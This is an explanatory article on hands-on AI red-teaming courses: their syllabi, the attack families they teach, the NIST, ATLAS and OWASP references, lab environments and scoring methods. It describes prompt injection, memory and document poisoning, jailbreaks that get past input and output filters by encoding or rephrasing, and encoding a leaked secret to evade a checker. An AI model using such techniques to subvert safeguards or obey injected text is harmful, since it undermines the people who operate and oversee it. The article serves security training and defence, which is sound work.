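# Hands-on training in attacking machine-learning systems: what the courses teach and how they are run

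## What AI red teaming is and why security professionals train for it

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or a careless user would, to find its failures before others do. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the adversary to show defenders their weaknesses. Security professionals who have to test AI products increasingly learn to do this in hands-on courses, where they attack deliberately vulnerable models and applications. These courses consist largely of labs, which are practical exercises with a set objective. Each lab has its own target, the model or application under attack. Some labs use the capture-the-flag (CTF) format, in which a successful attack reveals a secret string, the flag, that the learner submits for points. The skills are meant for assessments, which are scoped tests of real systems that end with a report of the findings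 and their severity.

The chip maker NVIDIA has its own AI red team, and its *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides the work into security and content red teaming. Security red teaming covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model and the system around it, and usually needs people with a security background. Content red teaming looks for outputs that are offensive or unsafe, or that make promises on the owner's behalf, and needs help from lawyers or ethics specialists. Either kind can involve imitating people who mean no harm. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) say testers should also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

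### Penetration tests, benchmarks and AI-assisted attacks

A penetration test is also an authorised attack, but on an organisation's networks and software. The tester typically looks for a specific mistake, such as unchecked input or a badly set permission, which the owner can often repair with a small change to the code. A model's failures are harder to diagnose because they come from training rather than from a line of code someone wrote, and an attack that works once may fail on the next attempt. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix.

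Practitioners disagree about whether AI red teaming should be separate from cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues want it to become a branch of cyber red teaming because attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or a database. Opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and they want separate centres for reporting its vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them. The first view seems better suited to products that connect a model to databases and tools. Yet the published work on the two kinds of red teaming barely overlaps. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. No cyber paper described an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper described scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers are a poor sample of what commercial testers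 do, but security professionals who move into AI work have to learn to attack AI components as well as ordinary software.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed method of scoring the results. The outcome is often an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that a person, a rule or another model scores as successful. Red teamers look for failures that the set doesn't yet include. NVIDIA points out that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a full score proves little, because developers can patch or train a model against the published prompts. A red teamer needs only one success to establish that a failure is possible, but that success doesn't show how often the failure would occur.

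In AI red teaming, the target is a model or the application around it, whatever tools the tester uses. People also use the term loosely for attacks on ordinary computer systems with the help of AI, which is a different activity. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, catalogued this kind of misuse of its products, it counted 13,873 actions in which attackers used the model as a tool, across 482 known techniques of conventional hacking.

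### The machine learning a tester needs

A spam filter is a machine-learning system called a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Engineers train the filter rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect training data, a large number of correctly labeled messages, and run an algorithm that adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The loss measures how wrong the output is on a given example, and training searches for parameters that keep the loss low. The algorithm computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

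A toy spam filter, with invented numbers, starts every message at a score of −1.0. It adds 2.0 for the word "free" and 1.5 for "winner", and subtracts 1.8 for "meeting". The filter turns the score *s* into a probability of spam, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and blocks any message with *p* above one half. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.5, so *p* is about 0.92 and the filter blocks it. If the message is spam, the loss is −ln *p*, about 0.08, which is low because the filter is right.

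An attacker can use the same mathematics but hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows which change to the message would raise the loss fastest. In the toy filter, the useful change is to add the word "meeting". Adding it twice lowers the score to −1.1 and the spam probability to 0.25, so the advertisement reaches the inbox with its sales pitch intact.

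A language model works similarly but with far more classes. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model works from is called its context. In a commercial product, the context includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's latest question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software also fetches documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a browser or a mail program, and act over several steps. The software adds the results of each step to the context.

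Language models receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and often fail to keep them apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to output a malicious link, and the link may appear in the summary even though the user typed nothing unusual.

### Threat models and access

Whether any of these attacks matters depends on the threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. Suppose a spammer opens an account with the mail provider, sends herself variants of an advertisement and checks which ones reach the inbox. She has black-box access because she sees only the filter's outputs. She could discover the effect of "meeting" by trial and error, but the provider might notice the traffic. A former employee who kept a copy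 of the parameters has white-box access and can work out the word's effect directly from them. Someone who knows the filter's general design but not its parameters has grey-box access.

An attack depends on what the attacker controls as well as what the attacker knows. A spammer who knows nothing about a filter's parameters could still control some of its training data by using several hundred accounts to mark junk as legitimate, then waiting for the provider to retrain the filter on those reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard taxonomy of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which treats knowledge and control separately. Under control it lists six capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model itself, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, plus the ability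 to send queries. It dates the poisoning of spam filters to 2008, well before the current generation of AI products.

The same paper describes white-box attacks as resting on very strong assumptions and useful mainly for worst-case testing, and black-box attacks as the most practical. A learner who breaks a model in a white-box lab has therefore shown that the weakness exists, but not that an outsider could exploit it.

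### The families of attack

Security professionals classify damage by which of three properties it affects. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends, confidentiality means that its secrets stay secret, and availability means that users can rely on it when they need it. The table sorts the main attacks by where the attacker intervenes and which property the attack damages. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for the losses that the table lists under confidentiality.

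| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker does | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | Changes the data so that the model learned from it misbehaves | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
| Evasion | Input | Changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output | Integrity |
| Extraction | Queries and outputs | Reconstructs the model, or a working copy of it, from its answers | Confidentiality of the model |
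| Model inversion | Outputs or parameters | Recovers features of the training data | Confidentiality of the data |
| Membership inference | Outputs | Decides whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality of the data |
| Prompt injection | A language model's context | Supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions | Any of the three |
| Jailbreak | Input to a language model | Obtains what the model's safety training should make it refuse | Integrity of the safety training |

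Prompt injection is direct if the attacker types the text and indirect if the model takes it in from a page, file or message, as in the email example. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under integrity, privacy and availability. They add a fourth heading for generative systems, misuse, which covers getting around the limits a developer has set on a model's use. Some attacks are specific to availability, such as inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time and energy.

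### NIST, ATLAS and OWASP

Testers need common names for what they find, and three public references supply most of them. One is NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, which defines the terms and classifies the attacks. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It gives every attack type an identifier (evasion is NISTAML.022) so that a report or syllabus can refer to it unambiguously. Vassilev has named curriculum development in higher education among the uses of the new index. The document is voluntary guidance.

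ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a knowledge base of how attackers behave, based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking, which most security professionals already know. Tactics are the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques are the ways of carrying out each stage, so a tester can use ATLAS to describe a whole attack. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project that finished a phase of work in April 2026. Users can now filter techniques by maturity. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so course material that follows it closely will need regular revision.

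The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of risks that developers and testers use to decide what to look at first. Its list for applications built on language models reached its third edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order:

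1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search layer behind RAG
10. improper output handling

OWASP keeps a separate list for agents. An older list, from 2023, covers machine learning in general. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10* indexes entries from that list on data poisoning and supply-chain attacks.

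For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of recorded incidents, and the two differed on the top risk, prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but we would also expect a low count if the attack did less damage in practice than testers fear, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from the count alone. A course that spends most of its hours on prompt injection is therefore based more on expert judgement than on recorded harm.

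### The skills gap

When NVIDIA described the training it ran at a security conference in 2023, it wrote that many security teams had to evaluate AI products without the skills to do so. NVIDIA has an interest in making this claim because it runs courses. Other evidence supports the claim, but there is little of it and some of it is old.

The best-known study is Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed the developer in charge of models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives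 this figure as 25 out of 28, but the detailed findings support the lower one. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack. One analyst, whose daily concerns were targeted phishing and malware, thought the subject looked "futuristic".

Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, six named model theft, and only two named adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. (The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so they should be treated as approximate.) Twenty-two of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields and ten were cybersecurity companies, which suggests that ordinary firms were, if anything, less prepared. However, Siva Kumar and colleagues left out start-ups and did their interviews before chatbots and agents became common products. Their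 figures describe the conditions that led to the courses and do not represent the workforce of 2026. Among other things, they proposed a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, and ATLAS now provides something close to this.

Academic studies since then have been small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that lack of exposure to the attacks and tools was a main obstacle to awareness. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants and found that practitioners put functionality first and had little awareness of security and privacy threats.

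Kakkad and colleagues then ran their own survey of 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Concern about attacks on machine learning was significantly associated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not with education (p = 0.101) or work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning. They conclude that machine-learning engineers in particular need security training. This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. It made six such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple testing would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet. The survey also measured how worried people were about these attacks, not whether they could carry one out or recognise one.

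## Who the courses are for, what they cover and how long they take

Kakkad and colleagues concluded that machine-learning engineers in particular need security training, but most commercial courses recruit people who already test networks and web applications for a living and teach them about models. OffSec, the training company that issues the widely recognised OSCP certificate in penetration testing, wrote in *Introducing OSAI* (2026) that its AI course is for experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers. Applied Technology Academy, a partner that sells OffSec's training, recommends OSCP or equivalent experience before starting. It requires no background in AI but recommends some familiarity with testing language models, so a newcomer might do better to take a shorter course first.

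SANS's *SEC536* has lower entry requirements. SANS, which also trains security professionals, wants learners to be comfortable with web interfaces and the general ideas of application security. Knowledge of Python and machine learning is optional. SANS suggests taking two of its general courses on hacking and penetration testing first. It also invites data scientists and the engineers who run machine-learning platforms, so that they can see their own systems as an attacker would.

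The providers' difficulty labels are a poor guide to what a course requires. SANS calls SEC536 intermediate, but a penetration tester who can't program could take it. Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, a $799 self-paced course, is for beginners but requires intermediate Python and basic machine learning.

### Five courses compared

NVIDIA's red team taught a two-day class at Black Hat USA 2023, a large security conference in Las Vegas. The class used 200 slides and more than 20 Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix explanation with runnable code. It began with NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic on arrays of numbers, and ended with algorithmic attacks on language models. Each module gave some theory and then applied it to a scenario. "It was a lot," the team wrote afterwards. Attendees took the notebooks home to continue at their own pace.

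Microsoft's AI red team first gave its workshop at Black Hat USA in 2024, after adapting it from the training it runs for other red teams inside the company. NDC's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* advertises a two-day version at a developers' event, where participants attack custom-built applications and then learn to strengthen them. The instructors also present real vulnerabilities from Microsoft's products and explain how they were fixed, which an outside training company would find hard to match. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* divides the subject into ordinary software flaws in AI systems, flaws specific to AI, and failures of "Responsible AI", which is close to what NVIDIA calls content red teaming.

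Anyone who can't attend can watch Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101*, a free series of ten episodes with access to labs. Two episodes cover the basics, four cover attacks and one covers defence. The last three teach PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating attacks. Microsoft recommends the series to machine-learning engineers and system architects as well as security staff.

OffSec's *AI-300* is by far the longest of the five courses, at 50 to 100 hours, and leads to a 24-hour practical exam. The newest and shortest comes from SpecterOps, a security firm. In *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy*, Chiles (2026) launched an on-demand platform with three free courses, arguing that some techniques suit a quicker format than a week-long class. Schroeder (2026) announced the course on language models in September, in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*.

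SpecterOps made that course in partnership with OpenAI. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, reports that it has eight hours of material in three areas: building and evaluating language-model systems, attacking them, and using AI for security work such as reverse engineering. The third is a different skill from AI red teaming. If the three areas get equal time, learners spend less than three hours on attacks. They get 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the course also introduces potential customers to an OpenAI product.

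In the table, a dash marks a detail that the provider's description omits.

| | NVIDIA, 2023 | Microsoft workshop (NDC) | SANS SEC536 | OffSec AI-300 | SpecterOps and OpenAI (Lagonsin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Security professionals of all backgrounds | Security professionals | Penetration testers, application security and machine-learning engineers, defenders, managers | Experienced penetration testers, red teamers and security engineers | Security practitioners who work with language models and agents |
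| Prerequisites | — | — | Web interfaces and general application security | OSCP-level skills recommended; no AI background required | — |
| Length | 2 days | 2 days | 3 days, or 18 hours self-paced | 50–100 hours | 8 hours |
| Delivery | Live class | Live workshop | In person, live online, or self-paced over 4 months | On demand | On demand, with 30 days' access |
| Price | — | 13,490 Norwegian kroner | Listed with each class | From $1,749 | — |
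| Labs | Over 20 notebooks | — | 15 full, 5 mini, 1 for set-up | — | — |
| Classical models | Most of the course | In part | Vision and model theft | Very little | Not listed |
| Language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Not listed | Ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Live teaching costs far more per hour than self-paced study. DEF CON's *AI SecureOps*, a two-day class at another Las Vegas security conference in August 2026, cost $2,000, or about $110 for each scheduled hour. OffSec's starting price works out at $17 to $35 an hour, but learners spend most of those hours working alone. A course with many labs may also have little time for each. SANS fits 15 full labs into 18 hours, which would allow 72 minutes for each if there were no lectures. With lectures, many of the labs must be short exercises,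 although learners keep a copy of the practice environment and can repeat them.

The companies claim more than these facts support. OffSec calls its certification "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding", but its announcement includes no results from learners to support this. SANS claims that the attacks in its course map directly to weaknesses that attackers exploit in working products today. That may be true of exposed servers and badly protected interfaces, but it is harder to accept for prompt injection, which would not have made OWASP's 2026 list on recorded incidents alone.

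### The SANS syllabus in order

SEC536 starts with how a language model processes input. Learners study tokens, embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), attention (which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one) and sampling (choosing one token from the likely candidates). SANS treats each as something an attacker can use. For example, splitting a forbidden word into unusual tokens can get it past a filter, and a very long context can weaken the influence of the developer's instructions. Because of sampling, an attack may also work once and fail the next time, which a tester needs to know before recording a result.

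Learners next practise reconnaissance, looking for the parts of an AI product that are visible from outside, such as model servers, the databases behind RAG and monitoring dashboards. They work out which model is behind a given interface and map every place where untrusted text could enter its context. They need this map to plan an indirect prompt injection, which works only if the model reads something the attacker can write to.

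The single attacks then progress from direct injection, which requires only a conversation with the model, to indirect injection, in which learners plant instructions in documents, emails and web pages. Next, they poison an assistant's memory or its document store, where the planted text can also affect later conversations. The first day ends with images and audio, including a lab on evading computer vision.

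On the second day, learners study jailbreaks after an explanation of safety training. SANS teaches that this training makes a model more likely to refuse but doesn't make other answers impossible, so the attacker tries to make another answer more likely than a refusal. Commercial products often have separate filters on inputs and outputs too, so learners practise identifying which layer blocked them before they try to get past it. SANS also promises to give the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique, though these rates apply to the models and settings originally tested and may well differ on newer models.

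The rest of that day covers attacks that any penetration tester would recognize. Exposed servers and dashboards leak keys, training files and users' past prompts. Response times can reveal a product's hidden instructions piece by piece. A carelessly designed interface may let users change settings they shouldn't, or send requests that run up the owner's bill, an attack known as denial of wallet.

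The last day starts with faults in the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). It then covers the software that displays the model's answers, where an attacker's text can run as code in another user's browser. Agents come last because attacking them draws on everything taught earlier. Someone who can inject instructions into an agent can use every tool the agent has, and the damage depends on how well the engineers have secured the systems behind those tools. Learners finish by attacking servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

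All the SANS labs have a named topic, so a learner who opens "Prompt Injection" already knows what to try. But in the last of OffSec's eleven modules, a complete engagement against a simulated company, learners have to choose and combine techniques themselves. They might find a document store during reconnaissance, plant a file that misleads an agent, and use the agent's tools to reach a server. OffSec teaches threat modelling in the tenth module. On a real assessment it would come near the start, since the threat model determines which attacks are worth trying, but teaching it late makes sense if learners first need to know what the attacks can do.

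### What university students learn instead

*CS 487/587 Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024) describes a University of Idaho course that ran from January to May. Students needed to know Python and basic linear algebra, probability, statistics and machine learning. They studied white-box and black-box evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and gave comparable attention to defences. Their exercises included attacks on malware classifiers, spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Four homework assignments made up 40 per cent of the grade, three quizzes made up 30 per cent, and a lecture presentation, a project and participation counted for 10 per cent each.

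Students who know the mathematics can derive an attack instead of just running one. If they can compute the gradient for a spam filter, they can also work out how the gradient changes after the owner retrains the filter to resist the attack, and try again. A student who has only used a ready-made tool may be stuck at that point.

Defence also has a different role in the two settings. SANS links each attack to the controls that would have stopped it, and Microsoft's workshop includes sessions on strengthening the applications that participants have attacked. This prepares testers to write recommendations for a client. The Idaho students had to implement defences, and Carnegie Mellon's 2023 graduate course had students build machine-learning systems before attacking and defending them. People who have built a defence can better judge what it requires and how well it works.

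The Idaho course description doesn't list prompt injection, agents or web interfaces. Graduates could probably defeat a malware detector, but they might never have checked which tools an assistant is allowed to use, which would be a serious gap for someone hired to test commercial chatbots.

### From classifiers to agents, 2023 to 2026

Five of NVIDIA's eight modules in 2023 were named after attacks on models in general: evasion, extraction, inversion, membership inference and poisoning. The others were an introduction, a module on assessments, and a final module that applied all of this to language models. OffSec's syllabus for AI-300 has no module on evading classifiers or on membership inference. Its closest modules are one on embeddings, in which learners recover sensitive data from the numbers that represent it, and one on the supply chain, which covers tampering with datasets and model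 weights. The rest deal mainly with agents, document stores, tool connections and servers.

SANS has kept somewhat more, with one of its 15 labs on computer vision and two that involve stealing a model. The August class at DEF CON combined prompt injection and agent misuse with authorisation failures that expose a company's other systems.

Courses that share instructors differ in a similar way. One undated edition of Microsoft's workshop, as Black Hat describes it, used Counterfit, an older Microsoft tool for attacking machine-learning models, alongside software for building language-model applications. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez, who taught the workshop at the NDC event, also lead the course sold by Informa Connect. Its outline covers prompt attacks, attacks over several turns of conversation, agents, and harmful content, with no separate treatment of classifiers.

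The syllabuses come from different companies, so some of the contrast between 2023 and 2026 reflects what each company chose to teach rather than a change over time. Conference courses also still cover the older subjects. Black Hat advertised more than 100 training courses for its August 2026 event, and at least one provider there taught both older and newer subjects. Givre's *What to Expect from GTK Cyber at Black Hat USA 2026* describes a four-day course that covers attacks on classical models on the same day as prompt injection, jailbreaks and the poisoning of document stores. On the final day, learners build agents for defensive work.

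Givre's company also ran a two-day course in which learners train their own classifiers to detect malware and phishing. It teaches classical machine learning as a tool for defenders, which gives attackers a continuing reason to study it. (Givre advertises 32 hours of content for this course. That can't all be class time unless the class meets for 16 hours a day.)

*Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, from NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute, was probably the best-known self-paced option for learning the older material. gentic.news' *adversarial ml* lists it as a hands-on course on poisoning, prompt injection and the extraction of training data. The listing is undated and comes from a third party, so it is weak evidence that NVIDIA still offers the course. The same list includes a free 2018 tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry, with interactive notebooks on adversarial examples and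 the mathematics of defending against them.

### Whether to drop the older attacks

The main argument for dropping the older attacks on classifiers is time. In an 18-hour course, every lab on a classifier replaces one on an assistant or agent, the systems many companies now want tested. The older attacks also need more mathematics, and requiring it would turn away many of the penetration testers the course is meant for. White-box labs also rest on assumptions about the attacker that NIST's taxonomy calls very strong, and few of the organisations in Microsoft's 2020 interviews saw adversarial examples as their main worry.

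Classifiers are still used throughout the security industry, in spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors. NVIDIA wrote in its account of the 2023 class that attackers get past such products every day. The company gave no figures, but spammers have an obvious reason to keep trying, and the arrival of language models would not have changed that.

Language-model products also contain classifiers, since the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs are often trained models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. SANS has its learners get past these filters by translating, encoding or rephrasing a request, which it calls classifier evasion. Learners who understand how a classifier separates its classes, rather than just knowing a list of tricks, can look for new inputs after developers have blocked everything on the list.

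"Poisoning" now refers to two kinds of attack. In most of the current labs, learners plant a document that the model will read when it answers a question, and the owner can repair the damage by finding and deleting the document. The older kind alters the training data and leaves the fault in the model's parameters. It is harder to repair, because the owner may have to train the model again, and a course that teaches only the newer kind leaves it out. Poisoning was the most common fear in Microsoft's interviews, which took place when the word meant only the older kind.

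Evasion and training-data poisoning therefore seem worth some hours even in a short course about language models. The case for teaching model inversion and membership inference is narrower, because these attacks matter mainly where the training data is sensitive, and judging their results takes some statistics. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient records needs a tester who can find out whether the model reveals them. For a shop that rents a language model to answer delivery questions, an agent that can issue refunds is a greater risk.

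## How the practice environment works and how attempts are scored

Every course needs to give learners a target they may legally attack and a way to find out whether an attack worked. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* is the open-source version of the environment the company built for its 2024 Black Hat workshop. Anyone can run its twelve challenges at home, though without several parts of the original workshop.

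### One attempt, from the challenge page to the scoreboard

Learners at the workshop start on a page that lists the challenges. At Black Hat, CTFd provided this page. CTFd is a general platform for capture-the-flag events that tracks each player's progress and ranks the players on a leaderboard. Each challenge links to a chat window, where the learner tries to meet an objective. One of the milder objectives is to make the chatbot swear about inflation. The chat application is a modified version of an existing project, Chat Copilot. Every challenge has its own running copy with its own configuration, so an instructor can give one chatbot a secret to protect and another a web page to read without either affecting the other.

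When the learner sends a message, the chat application adds the challenge's hidden instructions and the earlier conversation, then sends everything to a model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each Azure endpoint (an address where a model accepts requests) accepts a limited number of requests in a given period, and a full classroom can exceed that limit. At the workshop, a load balancer spread the requests over several endpoints. Microsoft wrote it to use the number of requests an endpoint will still accept, which Azure includes in its replies.

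A program can't easily tell whether a reply about inflation counts as swearing, so the learner submits the whole conversation to a scoring tool, where a reviewer scores it and can write feedback. If the reviewer passes it, the software submits the flag to CTFd for the learner, and the points appear on the leaderboard. For labs that require an AI-generated picture, learners use a separate upload page that sends the picture to the same reviewers.

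The public release includes the code for the scoring tool, the upload page and the load balancer, but doesn't use any of them. CTFd is optional, and Microsoft recommends it for larger events. By default, learners get a plain list of challenges with no leaderboard and no record of their progress, and they judge their own success. This works well enough when the objective is to find a secret word, but less well when success is a matter of judgement. Learners practising alone also miss the reviewer's feedback.

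Microsoft originally ran the labs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run and keep it separate from other programs on the computer. It managed them with Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. At home, a learner can start all the labs with a single command in Docker, a common container tool. One file describes every challenge and its objectives, and a script uses it to configure each chat application. An instructor can change an objective by editing that file, without rewriting the application.

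### Notebooks, virtual machines, containers and remote networks

Containers like Microsoft's are one of four common ways to deliver labs. NVIDIA used notebooks, which suit attacks on classifiers because learners can see and change each calculation. But notebooks are a poor imitation of a commercial product, which an attacker normally reaches through a web page or an API.

The practice environment that SANS learners keep is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside their own and can hold several connected services. It needs an Intel processor, 100 GB of free disk space and preferably 16 GB of memory. Recent Apple computers won't work because they use Apple's own processors. Some downloads are 40 to 50 GB, and SANS warns that learners who start them the night before class will probably not finish in time.

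OffSec hosts the targets for its AI-300 course on its own network, which learners reach through an encrypted connection called a virtual private network (VPN). Learners can therefore attack a whole simulated company without owning a powerful computer. Access ends after a set period, but learners who bought the course and exam together can pay to extend it by 30 days at a time.

| | Cost to the learner | Repeatability | Realism | Isolation from real systems |
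|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Low for small models | High if the model and software versions stay the same | Low | Weak, because the code usually runs with the learner's own permissions |
| Virtual machine | A suitable computer | High, because the learner can restore a saved copy | Medium to high | Strong if the network settings are right |
| Containers with a hosted model | A charge for each request to the model | High for the application, lower for the model | Medium | Good for the application, but every prompt goes to an outside company |
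| Remote network | Course fee and any extensions | Depends on how the provider resets the machines | Highest | Good, because the targets belong to the provider, but the learner's computer joins their network |

Some providers also host labs that open in a browser. Executive Offense's newsletter *Free AI Security Labs Update* recommends one of them to people who want to attack a language model without first spending an hour setting up Docker. It also lists ten free labs from the company 8kSec, which run in isolated cloud environments.

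Isolation matters most when the target can take actions as well as generate text. An agent with a working email account could send a learner's test message to a real person. Microsoft avoids this in its exercises on indirect prompt injection by having learners edit a mock web page. SANS asks learners to back up their computers before class and strongly advises against bringing one that holds sensitive data, which suggests that even a virtual machine isn't a complete safeguard.

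Isolation also restricts what a lab can include. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested AI systems on 70 challenges from Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode, and left one out because it required physical hardware that a container couldn't provide.

### Scoring by secret string

A scorer can wrongly count a failed attack as a success (a false pass) or a successful attack as a failure (a false fail).

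Capture-the-flag exercises score an attempt by whether the learner obtains a secret string, called a flag. Dreadnode notes that the flag either appears or doesn't, whereas someone testing a real product has to decide how much sensitive information an answer revealed, or whether partial compliance counts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how Crucible verifies solutions with cryptographically signed tokens, which players can't forge, and logs every input and output. If everyone's flag is the same, learners could still copy it from a colleague.

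*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a six-character secret in a model's instructions and then tried to extract one another's secrets. Many defences included decoys, so attackers couldn't trust the first plausible string they saw. Attackers sent their guesses to a separate checking service and identified the chat in which they had found the secret. The service allowed ten guesses for each defence.

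Some attackers extracted a secret, held it back in case it was a decoy, and later opened an empty chat to submit it. The records mark the empty chat as successful (a false pass) and the chat containing the real attack as unsuccessful (a false fail). Debenedetti and colleagues checked a sample and found that such cases were rare. Guessing could also produce a false pass. With ten guesses, an attacker would have almost no chance of finding a completely unknown string, but one who knew five of the six characters would have about a one in six chance of guessing the last, since it could be any of 62 letters and digits.

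A successful attack is more likely to be marked as a failure if a program searches the model's answer for the secret string than if the learner submits the string. One winning team had the model put each character on a separate line and label it as a digit, a capital or a small letter. A person can easily put the secret back together, but a simple search wouldn't find it. Requiring an exact match can also fail successful attacks. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, players had to make models output an exact phrase. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT often produced the phrase and then kept writing, so the answer didn't match and the attempt didn't count, even though the injection had worked.

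A flag also gives no credit for partial progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints when testing AI agents on conventional hacking challenges. Instructors could do the same, so that a learner who found the document store but failed to poison it would still get some points.

### Scoring by human reviewer

A human reviewer can recognise unexpected forms of success and explain to a learner why an attempt failed. But reviewers need time and knowledge of the subject. If a chatbot invents a convincing list of passwords, a reviewer who doesn't know the real ones may pass the attempt. A reviewer may also fail a genuine leak because the model encoded it or wrote it in a language the reviewer can't read.

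Two competent reviewers can also disagree about a borderline answer, so instructors need written criteria and, for anything that affects a grade, a second opinion. Grading this way is slow. Microsoft's red team and outside experts took months to produce and grade several hundred examples for checking the company's automated scorers. In a two-day class, a learner who waits an hour for a verdict loses much of the time available for a second attempt.

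### Scoring by another model

A judging model reads the target's answer and applies written criteria to it. Microsoft began using such judges in PyRIT, its tool for automating attacks, because simple text searches, such as an early one that looked for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal, couldn't handle more complicated objectives. In *Scoring Scorers*, Song (2026) reports that the judges that replaced this search sometimes counted replies as harmful when they were off-topic or only sounded dangerous. They also missed harmful answers that were accompanied by disclaimers and polite language.

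Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares judges with human verdicts. It gives precision, the share of a judge's reported successes that are correct, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge identifies. Two of the judge configurations use GPT-4o with different questions. One checks only whether the target refused and counts anything else as a success, while the other checks whether the answer achieved the objective. The published rates fit a set of 395 answers, 191 of which humans counted as successes, so we can calculate the number of errors.

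| Scorer | Successes found, of 191 | Failures passed, of 204 | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 191 | 0 | 48% |
| Judge that looks for refusals | 183 | 58 | 61% |
| Judge that looks for the objective | 134 | 17 | 38% |

The two judges have similar accuracy, 83 and 81 per cent, but would produce very different results for the same target. The one that looks for refusals would let many learners move on after an off-topic reply. The stricter one would reject nearly a third of the successful attacks, and those learners might abandon a technique they had used correctly. A third configuration, with the same model and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as the stricter judge, found only 105 of the 191 successes. Its written instructions probably differed. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer judge may well do better, but an instructor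 would have to check.

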